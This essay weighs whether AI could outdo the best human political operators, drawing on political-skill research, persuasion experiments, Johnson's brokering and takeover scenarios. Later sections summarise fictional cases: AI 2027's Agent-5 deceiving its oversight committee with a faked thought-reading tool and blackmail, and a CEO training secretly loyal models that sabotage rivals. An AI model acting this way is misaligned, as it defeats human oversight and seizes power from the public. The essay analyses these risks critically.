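# Will AI Systems Become Better Than the Best Human Political Operators?

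## What political skill is and what beating the best humans would mean

Political skill is the ability to get other people to support, join or carry out a course of action when they are free to refuse. Political operators are people whose work is winning support and arranging agreement, such as party leaders, whips, lobbyists, union organisers and campaign managers. A few, such as Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate of the 1950s, became famous for doing this far better than their peers. Researchers in AI safety and political communication are now asking whether AI systems could match or overtake operators of that rank.

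Political skill matters because most power in a working state or company changes hands through votes, appointments, contracts and promises. An AI that could reliably win allies and agreement might therefore gain a great deal of power without force, either for its owner or for itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems beat skilled humans at persuading strangers in typed conversation, and it describes several ways such systems could shift power. A campaign or lobbying firm with the best system might defeat rivals who have the stronger case. A developer could tilt contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for. An AI with aims that its overseers do not share could try to win over the people who audit it. The paper also notes that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities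 and activists compete with richer rivals.

### The components of political skill

A political operator does at least six things. The first is reading people, which means working out what they want, fear and would settle for, often from what they avoid saying. The second is persuading people, in speech and in writing. The third is making deals, which means finding terms that each side prefers to no deal. In legislatures this often takes the form of vote trading, or logrolling, where each side supports something the other cares about more. The fourth is building coalitions, which are groups of parties with different interests who agree to act together for a shared result. This is harder than striking a series of deals, because the concessions that bring in one member may drive out another. The fifth is building relationships, which takes years but brings access and information. The sixth is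 earning loyalty, so that people keep backing someone even when doing so harms their own interests.

The same person can be good at one of these activities and poor at another. A speechwriter may move thousands of people but negotiate badly. This unevenness matters more for AI, because researchers have tested its written persuasion against experts but have hardly tested some of the other activities against the best humans.

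Workplace psychologists have a measure of something close to political skill. *Development and Validation of the Political Skill Inventory* (Ferris, Treadway and colleagues, 2005) presented a questionnaire of eighteen statements that people rate about themselves. The questionnaire is based on a definition of political skill as understanding others at work and using that understanding to get them to act in ways that serve one's own goals or the organisation's. Political skill in this sense has four dimensions.

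- Social astuteness is accuracy in perceiving other people's motives and one's own part in a social situation.
- Interpersonal influence is the ability to adapt to the person and the setting so as to get the desired response. A sample item in QIC-WD's *Political Skill*, a 2022 summary for the child-welfare workforce, is "It is easy for me to develop good rapport with most people."
- Networking ability covers making useful connections, keeping them, and building coalitions out of them.
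- Apparent sincerity is the impression of being genuine and free of ulterior motives.

The scales here cover reading people, influence and relationships well. They include coalitions only as part of networking, and there is no separate scale for deal-making or loyalty.

*Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2014) pooled the existing studies of how political skill scores relate to job performance. *Political Skill* (Blickle, Frieder and Ferris, 2018) gives the main results as a correlation of .26 with task performance and .38 with contextual performance, which means cooperation and helpfulness beyond the formal job. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen employees is also the better performer about 58% of the time for a correlation of .26 and about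 62% for .38, compared with 50% by chance. The relation varied widely between settings, from roughly zero to above .5, and was stronger in jobs with more social contact. It remained after Munyon and colleagues controlled for personality and general mental ability.

These numbers are modest, and some of the relation may come from how performance is measured. Many of the studies use supervisors' ratings, and someone who is good at managing impressions will manage the supervisor's too. Moser, Ebner and colleagues found this pattern for a related trait, self-monitoring, which is the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to the company one is in. It correlated only .12 with job performance, and influence over supervisors' ratings seemed to drive the link. For an employer this influence is a defect in the measure, but it is fairly close to political skill itself, since getting a favourable verdict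 from a person with power over you is a political achievement. Blickle and colleagues describe some harder evidence from a study of car salespeople, in which those who combined extraversion with high political skill sold the most cars.

Evidence from actual politicians is thin. For *Politician Personality, Machiavellianism and Political Skill as Predictors of Performance Ratings*, Silvester, Wyatt and Randall gave the inventory to 231 local politicians in England and Wales and collected ratings of most of them from 749 political colleagues and 729 council officers. Inventory scores correlated with ratings of the politicians' resilience and analytical skill, but not with ratings of how well they related to others, where a link would be most expected. When the analysis also included personality, age, gender and experience, the inventory only approached statistical significance as a predictor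 of the ratings. *Political Effectiveness at Work* (Silvester and Wyatt, 2018) later said that political skill predicted these ratings, a stronger claim than the regressions support.

The inventory also leaves out covert and deceptive methods. *Towards the Dark Side of Political Skill*, a thesis based on three samples of full-time employees, proposes a separate ten-item scale for them. The local politicians and officers in the British study associated good performance with less secrecy, deception and "blood sports", although Silvester and colleagues suggest checking whether successful politicians are just better at hiding them.

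Ferris and colleagues found no correlation between their inventory and general mental ability. If that held for machines, a system could be superb at mathematics and programming and still be a poor political operator. This is weak evidence, though, because it rests on people's descriptions of themselves and on differences between humans, which are small next to the differences between successive AI systems. Reasoning ability does seem to help in elections. Silvester and Wyatt report that critical thinking and communication skill, as a British party assessed them in its prospective candidates, predicted both vote share and swing in the 2005 general election. A chatbot can agree strongly with all eighteen of the inventory's statements without having any political skill, so a useful test for AI has to measure what other people do in response to it.

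### Skill, standing and scale

How people respond to a political operator depends on standing and scale as well as skill. Standing is the office, reputation, record of kept promises and power to reward or punish that make others take a person seriously. People return a finance minister's calls whether or not the minister is charming. Scale is how many people someone can reach and how fast.

Political skill is hard to separate from standing in a human career because skill helps build standing. Blickle and colleagues describe research in which reputation accounted for part of the link between political skill and job performance. In another study they cite, politically skilled employees turned good past performance into more personal power, while unskilled colleagues with similar records did not. An observer watching a veteran operator therefore sees the effects of both skill and the standing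 it has built over decades. Luck and circumstance also make skill harder to judge. Silvester and colleagues point out that an election result can owe more to how the party is doing nationally than to anything the candidate did.

An AI system would enter a negotiation with no constituency, no history of favours repaid and, usually, no power to punish anyone. Its obvious advantage is scale. The median professional canvasser recruited by Hackenburg and colleagues had held around 10,000 conversations in their career. A company with enough computing capacity can run that many at once, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Reach is still limited, because platforms verify accounts and people ignore most of the messages they receive. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so reach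 may matter more than quality for mass persuasion.

That advantage does not carry over to every kind of politics. If an AI with the ability of an average canvasser spoke to every voter in a marginal constituency, it might shift more votes than a great orator could, yet be no use for winning over the one committee chair who is blocking a bill. A win for that campaign would be evidence of the AI's scale, but little evidence of its skill. Speed is harder to classify because it contributes to both scale and skill. A persuader who can produce a long, detailed answer in a second has an advantage even in a single conversation.

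### How researchers test an AI persuader

Most of the systems in question are language models. They are first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then apply post-training, which is further training that shapes the model's behaviour or improves a particular skill, such as persuasion. They might show the model good answers to imitate, or reward outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

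Whoever deploys a model can steer it with a prompt, a set of written instructions it receives along with the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, prompted their models to change attitudes by supplying information. A test therefore measures a particular model under particular instructions, and a bad prompt can make a strong persuader look weak. A model that takes a series of actions, such as sending messages or negotiating, towards a goal with limited human direction is usually called an AI agent.

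The standard measure of success is the persuasive effect, which is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, measured against a control group. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on political attitudes, participants first rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a persuader or to a control conversation with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they rated the policy again.

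The control group matters because answers drift when people rate the same thing twice. Suppose every group starts at an average of 50. The people who talked to an AI finish at 59, those who talked to a human persuader at 56, and the control group at 51. The AI's persuasive effect is 59 − 51 = 8 percentage points, the human's is 5, and the AI's advantage is 3. Real analyses use a regression that also adjusts for each person's starting attitude, the issue and differences between individual persuaders. An 8-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

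Moving a slider also has no consequences for the person who moves it. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. This is real behaviour, but the stakes are tiny compared with those a legislator faces when defying the party line. Effects can also fade, so it matters when researchers take the second measurement. For deals and coalitions, researchers need to measure other outcomes, such as the value of the terms each side obtains or whether an agreement holds.

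### Which humans, and in which role

"Better than humans" could mean better than the average person, the trained professional, the best individual or the best team. The human persuaders in the same experiments give a rough idea of how much these standards differ. Ordinary members of the British public, recruited online, had a persuasive effect of 4.7 points. The top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants reached 7.2 points and professional canvassers 6.9, so carefully selected amateurs did about as well as professionals. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3. An AI with an effect of 6 points would therefore have been more persuasive than the public but less persuasive than the other three groups.

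An AI that beat the debaters would still not have been tested against the best politicians. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters. Beating the average of an expert group is also a weaker result than beating its best member. Best-human level means performance equal to that of the most capable individuals at a task. This is easy to identify in chess, where players have ratings, but harder in politics. Politicians have no managers and no agreed performance standards, as Silvester and colleagues observe, and different people can judge the same conduct good or bad. After any AI victory, someone will therefore object that the best humans were not tested, and for now that objection will often be correct.

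A team would be harder to beat than the best individual. A serious campaign or whips' office combines pollsters, lawyers, writers and people with wide contacts, and each covers for the others' weaknesses. It may well use AI too. Superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond any human's, is a stronger claim still, and writers differ on how far beyond they mean.

The test depends as much on the AI's role as on its opponent. If an AI acts openly in its own name, people know it is an AI and may ask whether its word binds anyone, including its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). If it advises a human on whom to call and what to offer, the human supplies the standing but may ignore the advice or carry it out badly. The AI can also write messages that go out under a human's name, so that recipients believe they are dealing with a person. This combines the AI's speed with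 the human's standing, but only until someone finds out or asks to meet.

Success in one role transfers poorly to the others. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached their debaters with a tool showing what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters' persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount, so a strong AI persuader is not necessarily a strong coach. Live advice during a conversation might work better than practice beforehand. The experimenters did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, so the results are a better guide to undisclosed AI than to AI acting openly. In earlier work that they cite, labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect, so disclosure may matter little for policy arguments. Promises are a harder case because their value depends on who makes them, while a listener can weigh an argument without knowing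 its source.

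## The view that AI will far surpass the best human operators

Some writers expect AI to surpass the best human operators by a wide margin, as chess programs surpassed the best human players. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential version of this view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on these superpowers, Bostrom thought social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, gain support and steer people towards the actions it wanted.

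Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could outmanoeuvre any single party leader would still fall short if the world's politicians, diplomats and advertisers could match it by working together. This standard is far higher than best-human level. It is also higher than the one in a view associated with the forecast *AI 2027*, that expert skill would be enough if an AI could run many fast copies of itself. Bostrom did not think an AI had to start with strong social skills, because a system that was very good at AI research could build them. In his takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself and then pretends to be nice while it prepares.

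The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same summary, doubted that more intelligence would bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. A supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no dominance. Bostrom's side therefore still has to explain how greater intelligence would win people's agreement, though Davis's argument does not show that an AI would lack social skill.

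In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In Bostrom's scenario, by contrast, great social skill can come late, as a product of great general intelligence. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, guessed the reverse of Altman's order, reasoning that evolution has selected humans for persuading one another but hardly at all for mathematics, so machines should surpass humans more easily at mathematics. The commenter admitted that the persuasive writing of current models counts against this.

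AI beat champion debaters in experiments in 2026, which gives Altman's view some support. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the results definitive, but Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) points out that the AI performed only at human level when it had to write at human speed and length.

Altman later described a stranger possibility in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He worried that a model the whole world talks to might "accidentally take over the world" by subtly convincing everyone of something, with no intention behind it. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. But Altman's scenario depends mainly on scale, so a model could have that effect even if it were no more persuasive in any one conversation than a decent teacher.

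### Persuasion as market making

A 2026 argument tries to explain how intelligence could produce agreement by comparing persuasion to market making. It starts from the claim that the easiest way to get someone to do a thing is to convince them that it is in their interests. This is easiest when it is true, because the persuader can then show them real evidence. For example, a whip does not need much charm to persuade a member if the whip can point to the clause that brings a hospital to the member's district.

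A persuader who deals only on their own account soon runs out of such offers, since only so many actions benefit both them and the other person. They can get round this by becoming a broker. In finance, a market maker stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices. Sellers accept a slightly lower price because they don't have to wait for a buyer. A political broker does much the same with favours. I may have nothing you want, but I may know somebody who does and who wants something you have. If I arrange the exchange, you both gain, and I can get gratitude, information or a favour to call in later.

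A broker who knows what more people want can find more of these exchanges. An AI could keep track of far more people than any human could, search far more combinations, and explain to each person what they stand to gain in terms that suit them. It might also know enough law, medicine or engineering to solve some people's problems itself. This emphasis on search has some theoretical support. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) uses computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to argue that computation is a key driver of how hard it is to produce persuasive messages, for both brains and machines. That result is about messages, however, and applies to bargains among legislators only by analogy.

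The last step in the argument is that an AI could also deceive, flatter or play on people's fears, so what it could achieve honestly is only a lower bound on what it could achieve. For sufficiently intelligent models, the argument goes, even this lower bound would be well above human level. The inference is valid, but the conclusion depends on whether an honest AI broker would beat the best human, who is free to lie.

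If it would, the consequences could be serious even though nobody is tricked. Each deal gives the AI broker more information and access, which lead to more deals, and people with problems start coming to it on their own. Each of them might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but someone who turns down a good offer loses the benefit of the deal and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting.

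### Lyndon Johnson as a broker

The historical model for the argument is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate from 1953 to the end of 1960, as Robert Caro portrays him in the biography *Master of the Senate* (2002). *Lyndon B. Johnson*, an official Senate history, reports that his two predecessors, Scott Lucas and Ernest McFarland, struggled to hold the party together and lost their seats in 1950 and 1952. The leader had little formal authority. However, another Senate history describes a post that had grown stronger in the 1930s and early 1940s before passing to a series of lacklustre leaders, so some of its weakness may have been due to them.

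*The Great Societizer*, The Nation's review of Caro, describes how a senator normally gained power by building up enough seniority for a good committee seat and then waiting years more for the chairmanship. Lyndon Johnson rose faster, going from freshman in 1949 to whip in 1951 and minority leader in 1953, according to The American Prospect's *The Years of Lyndon Johnson*.

Committee seats were among the first things Johnson traded. Because seniority largely decided who got them, many senators sat on committees they would have swapped. According to the market-making argument, Johnson treated all 203 seats as possible trades. That number looks right for the two parties together, since under the arrangements in Legislative Procedure's *1947 Minutes* (1947), fourteen committees had thirteen members each and Appropriations had twenty-one. As leader of one party, Johnson would have had direct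 influence over only about half of them, but he used it boldly. Time's *Sense & Sensitivity*, a magazine profile from his years as leader, describes how he set out to move two promising newcomers, Mike Mansfield and Stuart Symington, ahead of their seniors onto Foreign Relations and Armed Services. His patron Richard Russell warned him that seniority was the most sensitive thing in the Senate.

A senator's bargaining power over committee seats could change, as it did for Wayne Morse of Oregon, who had left the Republicans to sit as an independent. In January 1953, according to the U.S. Senate, the Republican leader and Johnson both submitted committee lists that dropped Morse from Armed Services and Labor, and only seven senators backed his attempt to get the seats back. Two years later, Morse's support gave the Democrats control of the chamber. Time's *The 84th's Temper* reported that when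 Johnson was asked about Morse's committee wishes, he said, "whatever he wants, he's going to get it."

Johnson also traded in favours. Dalrymple's *Master of the Senate* (2003), an account of a talk by Caro, reports that Caro's book describes twenty sources of power that Johnson found or created. One was his friendship with Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. Johnson was the only senator who could ask Rayburn for specific things on a colleague's behalf. He did so, and then made sure the colleague knew that he owed a favour and would need Johnson again. Johnson also learned who needed campaign money, who needed a vote to go a certain way and who only needed to be seen voting a certain way. The New York Review of Books' *Lyndon Johnson* adds that he took over the negotiation of bills from the committee chairmen and moved most of the real decisions off the Senate floor. More and more of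 the Senate's bargaining therefore went through Johnson, who knew what everybody wanted, and this put him in the position of a market maker.

Johnson's best-known success is the Civil Rights Act of 1957, the first since Reconstruction, and Caro calls the way he assembled the votes "legislative genius". According to the U.S. Senate, Johnson got it through by removing its key enforcement provisions. Senators on each side got something they could accept, but much of the harm fell on Black southerners, who needed the enforcement and had no part in the negotiations. A broker can be superb at finding agreement among the people present without the agreement being good for anyone else.

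*Lessons from Lyndon Johnson*, a blogger's reading of Caro, concludes that Johnson was far more skilled than nearly all the professional politicians around him, which is its most important point for AI. If he was that far ahead, ordinary professionals work well below the skill ceiling, the level beyond which more ability brings little or no improvement in results. This doesn't show how close Johnson came to that ceiling, and some scholars doubt that leaders' skill explains as much as biographers suppose.

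### A trade that no pair could make

A small example shows what a broker adds. Suppose three legislators, Adams, Baker and Cole, each chair a committee that is holding up one bill, and any bill a chair releases will pass. Adams wants an irrigation bill held in Baker's committee, Baker wants a harbour bill held in Cole's, and Cole wants a hospital bill held in Adams's. Each chair would annoy some supporters by releasing the bill. The numbers are what the passage of each bill is worth to each legislator.

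| | Irrigation bill (Baker can release) | Harbour bill (Cole can release) | Hospital bill (Adams can release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | +5 | 0 | −2 |
| Baker | −2 | +5 | 0 |
| Cole | 0 | −2 | +5 |

Adams and Baker cannot make a deal that benefits both. If Baker releases the irrigation bill, Adams gains 5 and Baker loses 2, and Adams can offer only the hospital bill in return, which is worth nothing to Baker. Baker and Cole have the same problem, and so do Cole and Adams. But if all three release their bills, each gains 5 and loses 2, ending up 3 ahead. Someone who knows what all three want can truthfully tell each of them that they will be better off going along, and can ask each for a favour worth less than 3.

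The example assumes that legislators can trade only in bills. If Adams could give Baker something else worth 3, such as help with fundraising, they could make a deal without Cole that left Adams 2 better off and Baker 1 better off. Johnson's stock of favours worked partly like this, as a kind of money. The three-way deal is also fragile, because once Adams has her irrigation bill, she can avoid a loss of 2 by breaking her promise to Cole. A computer may be very good at finding such deals, but someone still has to make sure the promises are kept. That takes standing, which a new AI system would not have.

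The number of possible trades grows very fast with the number of people. The Senate of the 1950s had 96 members, who could form 4,560 pairs or 142,880 groups of three. A thousand people could form 499,500 pairs or about 166 million groups of three. If one group of three in every ten thousand had a worthwhile trade, Johnson's Senate would have about 14 and the thousand people more than 16,000. No human could check all 166 million groups, but software could if it had the numbers in the table. Kidney exchange programmes already use algorithms to find such trades among patients whose willing donors do not match them, but those patients and their doctors want the computer to have the data.

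The gains grow much more slowly than the number of combinations. A legislator has one vote on each bill and a limited list of things she wants, so many trades rule each other out. Adams cannot gain more than her whole list is worth, however many people join. A bigger network mainly makes it more likely that someone can supply each item on the list. Extra members can even make a broker's work harder. According to the U.S. Senate history, the 1958 elections raised the number of Democrats from 49 to 65, and Johnson soon found the larger majority harder to keep united than the narrow one.

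### Personal data, inconsistent wants and general intelligence

Believers in very persuasive AI also have arguments that do not depend on brokerage. One is that most people have written a great deal about themselves online. Friends are often better than strangers at persuading us because they know what we care about, and an AI that had read years of someone's messages might know more than their friends do. For a broker, though, the most valuable facts are the ones people hide, such as the smallest concession that would win a senator's vote. Johnson learned these by talking to senators constantly. An AI would need senators to confide in it, and they may not, even if they trust it to choose a hotel. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman said that users had consistently reported ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, but also that people trust other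 people much more than an AI, even when they shouldn't.

A second argument is that people's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose a legislator prefers a tax cut to a new road, the road to a school, and the school to the tax cut. Someone who controlled the order of the offers could ask her for a small favour at each swap, until she had given away three favours and was back to the bill she started with. Few people are that inconsistent, and most would notice by the second time round. But milder inconsistencies are common, and a persuader who could see them would know which answer each framing of a question favoured.

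Another argument is that an AI could combine the styles of many human persuaders. Every successful salesman, preacher or cult leader fails to persuade most people, but most people are probably susceptible to somebody. Suppose three persuaders can each win over 30% of an audience, and no listener falls for more than one of them. A system that could imitate all three, and tell which one suited each listener, would win over 90% without being better than any of the three at their own style. I find this the most convincing of these arguments because it doesn't require a new kind of persuasion. But the system would have to pick the right style for each person, and convincingly use styles that may depend on a body, a voice or a shared past.

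The broadest argument is based on general intelligence. People who score well on intelligence tests tend to do better in almost every line of work, so a system with far more intelligence should do better in politics too. But the link is stronger in some occupations than in others, and the evidence for politics is mixed. Political skill scores were not correlated with mental ability, but critical thinking did predict how well British candidates did in elections. As Davis argued with the elephant, even a strong link among humans would not show that it continues far beyond the human range.

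### Lies, threats and rival brokers

Critics of the market-making argument deny that honesty is the easy way to persuade people, because exaggeration often works better. They point out that public health officials have spent decades truthfully telling people to eat well, while fad diets have spread through celebrities. They also cite Arnold Schwarzenegger, who tricked Sylvester Stallone into making a bad film. Defenders reply that the health campaigns fail because giving up comfort today for benefits thirty years away is a poor trade, while fad diets deliver something people want now, such as a feeling of control or belonging. They add that liars lose credibility with anyone they deal with repeatedly, and that people are suspicious of strangers because strangers can lie and disappear.

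The point about repeated dealing is good and fits legislatures well. The point about diets is weaker, because if whatever people choose counts as being in their interest, then all successful persuasion is a fair trade by definition. Defenders say we should ask which preferences predict what people do, but this helps only if somebody identifies those preferences beforehand. And if people buy a diet to lose weight and get a sense of belonging instead, selling it to them is hardly *honest* persuasion. The objection also applies to the lower bound itself. An AI free to exaggerate would be even more persuasive, so the critics have not shown that AI will be weak. But an honest AI would be competing with humans who exaggerate, and its advantage in finding deals would have to outweigh their advantage in lying. Nobody seems to have tested this on working politicians.

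Johnson is an awkward model for honest trade, because he also bullied people. Dalrymple reports Caro quoting Senator Henry Jackson's recollection that Johnson would "charm you or knock your block off, or bribe you or threaten you". The journalists who named his manner "the Treatment" listed "the hint of threat" among its tones. Defenders answer that the leadership gave him almost nothing to threaten with at first, so his power must have come from the trading. On their reading, Johnson badgered senators to show them which of the hundreds of votes he cared about, and therefore where helping him would earn the most gratitude and refusing would do them the most harm.

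This is partly convincing. A broker whom everyone needs can punish people just by declining to help them next time, and an AI in that position would have the same hold over its clients. But Johnson had been friends with Rayburn since the 1930s, long before he had any committee seats to trade, and the job he inherited let him help strip Morse of two committees in his first month. He started with some standing as well as skill. An AI with no standing would have to make its early deals on the quality of its offers alone.

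A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong post, concludes that the most effective persuasion is bribery or blackmail, and that AI will therefore become vastly superhuman at persuasion because it can discover everyone's secrets and desires. That may be true and would be alarming, but blackmail works by making refusal unbearable, so it falls largely outside political skill as defined here. It also works only on people who believe the blackmailer will carry out the threat.

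Competition between brokers might limit the danger. If two equally good AIs both spot the loop between Adams, Baker and Cole, neither can demand a favour worth nearly 3 from each of them, because the other will offer the same deal for less. People might also have their own AIs to compare offers and bargain for them. Defenders doubt that the competitors would stay equal. A slightly better broker finds trades that the others miss, and can use what it gains to get information and access that widen its lead, until one system dominates. It is uncertain whether small leads would grow this way, since nothing stops a legislator from telling several brokers what she wants. Competition reduces what an AI can keep from its deals, and so the power it gains, but it does not make the AI less persuasive, and two rival systems could both be far better than any human operator.

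Society may push back too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's view that power is mostly an efficient market, in which people notice a new trick and adapt to it, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The essay responds with examples of powerful figures in history who succeeded anyway. A superintelligent AI could pick one or more human proxies and help them take over a country. The historical cases show that resistance sometimes fails, but they are a selected sample, because the many ambitious people whom rivals stopped early did not become famous. An AI would have to tell in advance which potential proxies would succeed and which would be stopped.

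## The view that expert skill at very large scale would be enough

On this view, an AI does not have to be better at politics than the best human if enough copies of it work together. Copies that are merely expert, but think fast, share one memory and read an organisation's internal messages, might achieve what no human operator could. For example, an AI that couldn't tell in advance which human proxy would succeed might back a hundred of them and drop the ones who failed.

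*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about this kind of system. A fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 400,000 copies of an AI called Agent-5, which share a memory bank. That is about 750 copies for each of the 535 members of the US Congress. Later in the story, the copies think about 200 times as fast as a person, so if a senator takes a minute to reply, a copy can do more than three hours' worth of thinking about what to say next.

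In preparatory work, producing many drafts can partly substitute for skill. If an AI system's letters vary in quality as a human lobbyist's do, the best of 1,000 drafts will usually be about as good as the letter the lobbyist writes once in a thousand attempts. But the extra drafts help only if someone can pick out the best one, which takes a good sense of how the recipient will react.

If the copies also share a memory, what one hears from a senator's aide at nine o'clock is available at ten to another that is talking to the committee chair. A human lobbying firm can hire 750 people, but they forget things, guard their best contacts and leave for competitors. Copies that cannot learn from their conversations gain much less, because each knows only what the first one knew.

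The argument is easiest to accept for hacking. In an earlier chapter of *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. A failed hack usually does the attacker little harm, and one success may be enough. A clumsy approach to a senator does more damage, because she remembers it and tells her colleagues. Her time is also limited, so 750 copies can't all meet with her.

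Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the story's text, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that even if persuasion topped out at the level of the best humans, a single system could combine Bill Clinton's charm with Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and the strategic ability of Dominic Cummings, the British campaign strategist. Alexander also doubts that the limit is so low. If nature capped charisma near Clinton's level, many people would be bunched just below the cap, but Clinton looks like a rare outlier on a bell curve. This is a reasonable argument about charisma as a trait, but political results could level off sooner, because more charisma makes no difference once a committee chair is already willing to release a bill.

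### Agent-5 and its overseers

In the story, a leaked memo warns that Agent-5's predecessor, Agent-4, may be working against its developers. The US government responds with an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

The next chapter, "Superhuman Politicking", takes place in November 2027 (2027 was the authors' most likely year for such systems, though their median estimates were later). Agent-5 has the company's email and Slack messages, and uses them to work out what would make the committee stop the project and what would make it relax. The committee never sees evidence that would make it stop the project, but quickly receives reassuring evidence that looks excellent. For example, Agent-5 builds a tool that supposedly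 reads a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this persuasion as fairly easy. The committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind, so the committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy. When China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, the company's leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning, and he sides with them.

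In the ending where the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly by December. It appears on video as a charismatic avatar and gives better advice than any employee they have had. Most of them use it for hours a day, and losing it would feel partly like losing a best friend. The few who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who accept. Agent-5 then starts to shade its advice and trade favours, for instance by mentioning that a certain senator might support an official's plans if the official helped with something she wants. Lyndon Johnson did the same, but he could be in only one office at a time. Agent-5 mostly keeps to the rules, and might blackmail a stubborn official only when it is extremely sure of not being caught.

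Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. They call Agent-5's methods ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, and add that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. Alexander likewise thinks little would change without superpersuasion, here meaning persuasion a step or more beyond that of the most charismatic humans. But the Agent-5 they depict is far more capable than a typical lobbyist. Its politics score in December 2027 is 4.0, which falls in a band labelled "wildly superhuman" on a scale that also has bands for amateurs and human professionals.

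The note about lobbyists is only partly right. Agent-5 wins over the committee mostly by faking evidence and controlling the monitoring system, and a typical lobbyist could not build a convincing fake mind-reading tool. The officials come to depend on Agent-5 because it forecasts and plans better than they can. So the story makes it plausible that ordinary political skill would be enough for a system that is far superhuman at other things and whose overseers already favor it. If Agent-5 had only a lobbyist's abilities in every field, it would be more like an enormous lobbying firm, which is a real political force but not one that governments usually lose control to.

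*AI 2027* is also a scenario, not evidence. It is presented as a best guess and one of many possible futures. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. But the committee gives way because the writers decided it would. The exercises cannot show whether a real committee would do the same, at least in versions where the participants have to decide how persuasive the AI is. The scenario is useful for showing which steps would have to happen, and some of them, such as overseers accepting polished but false reassurance, could be tested separately.

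### A chief executive with a loyal AI

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a variant in which the AI serves a person. Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check afterwards which goals it has, that one company is well ahead of the others, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. He admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to instil goals that you can't check.

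The chief executive starts with an unmonitored copy of an existing model that never refuses a request. He has it train the company's next models to be secretly loyal to him. The government soon sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but the loyalty is already in place. When some committee members consider seizing more power for themselves, the AI deters them by exaggerating the risks. The AI and the committee then persuade the government to put all American computing power for advanced AI into a single project, which in practice runs on the company's AI.

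Much of what follows is familiar political work. The AI writes the chief executive's speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post. It also helps other ambitious people, but it helps him and his allies more, and sometimes sabotages his rivals at decisive moments. It runs or codes the algorithms behind most social media sites, and slightly favours good stories about him. A politician close to the chief executive wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, until the president has little real power.

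Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator with AI's help, assuming AI itself does not take over. These are personal guesses, and the tenfold spread reflects how little evidence there is to base them on.

A reader objected that tilting feeds and quietly sabotaging opponents would not make much difference. He guessed, with low confidence, that these tactics could multiply the chief executive's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a Bayes factor of at most ten. How much that would matter depends on the chief executive's initial odds.

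| Chance without the AI | Odds without the AI | Odds multiplied by ten | Chance with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | about 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |

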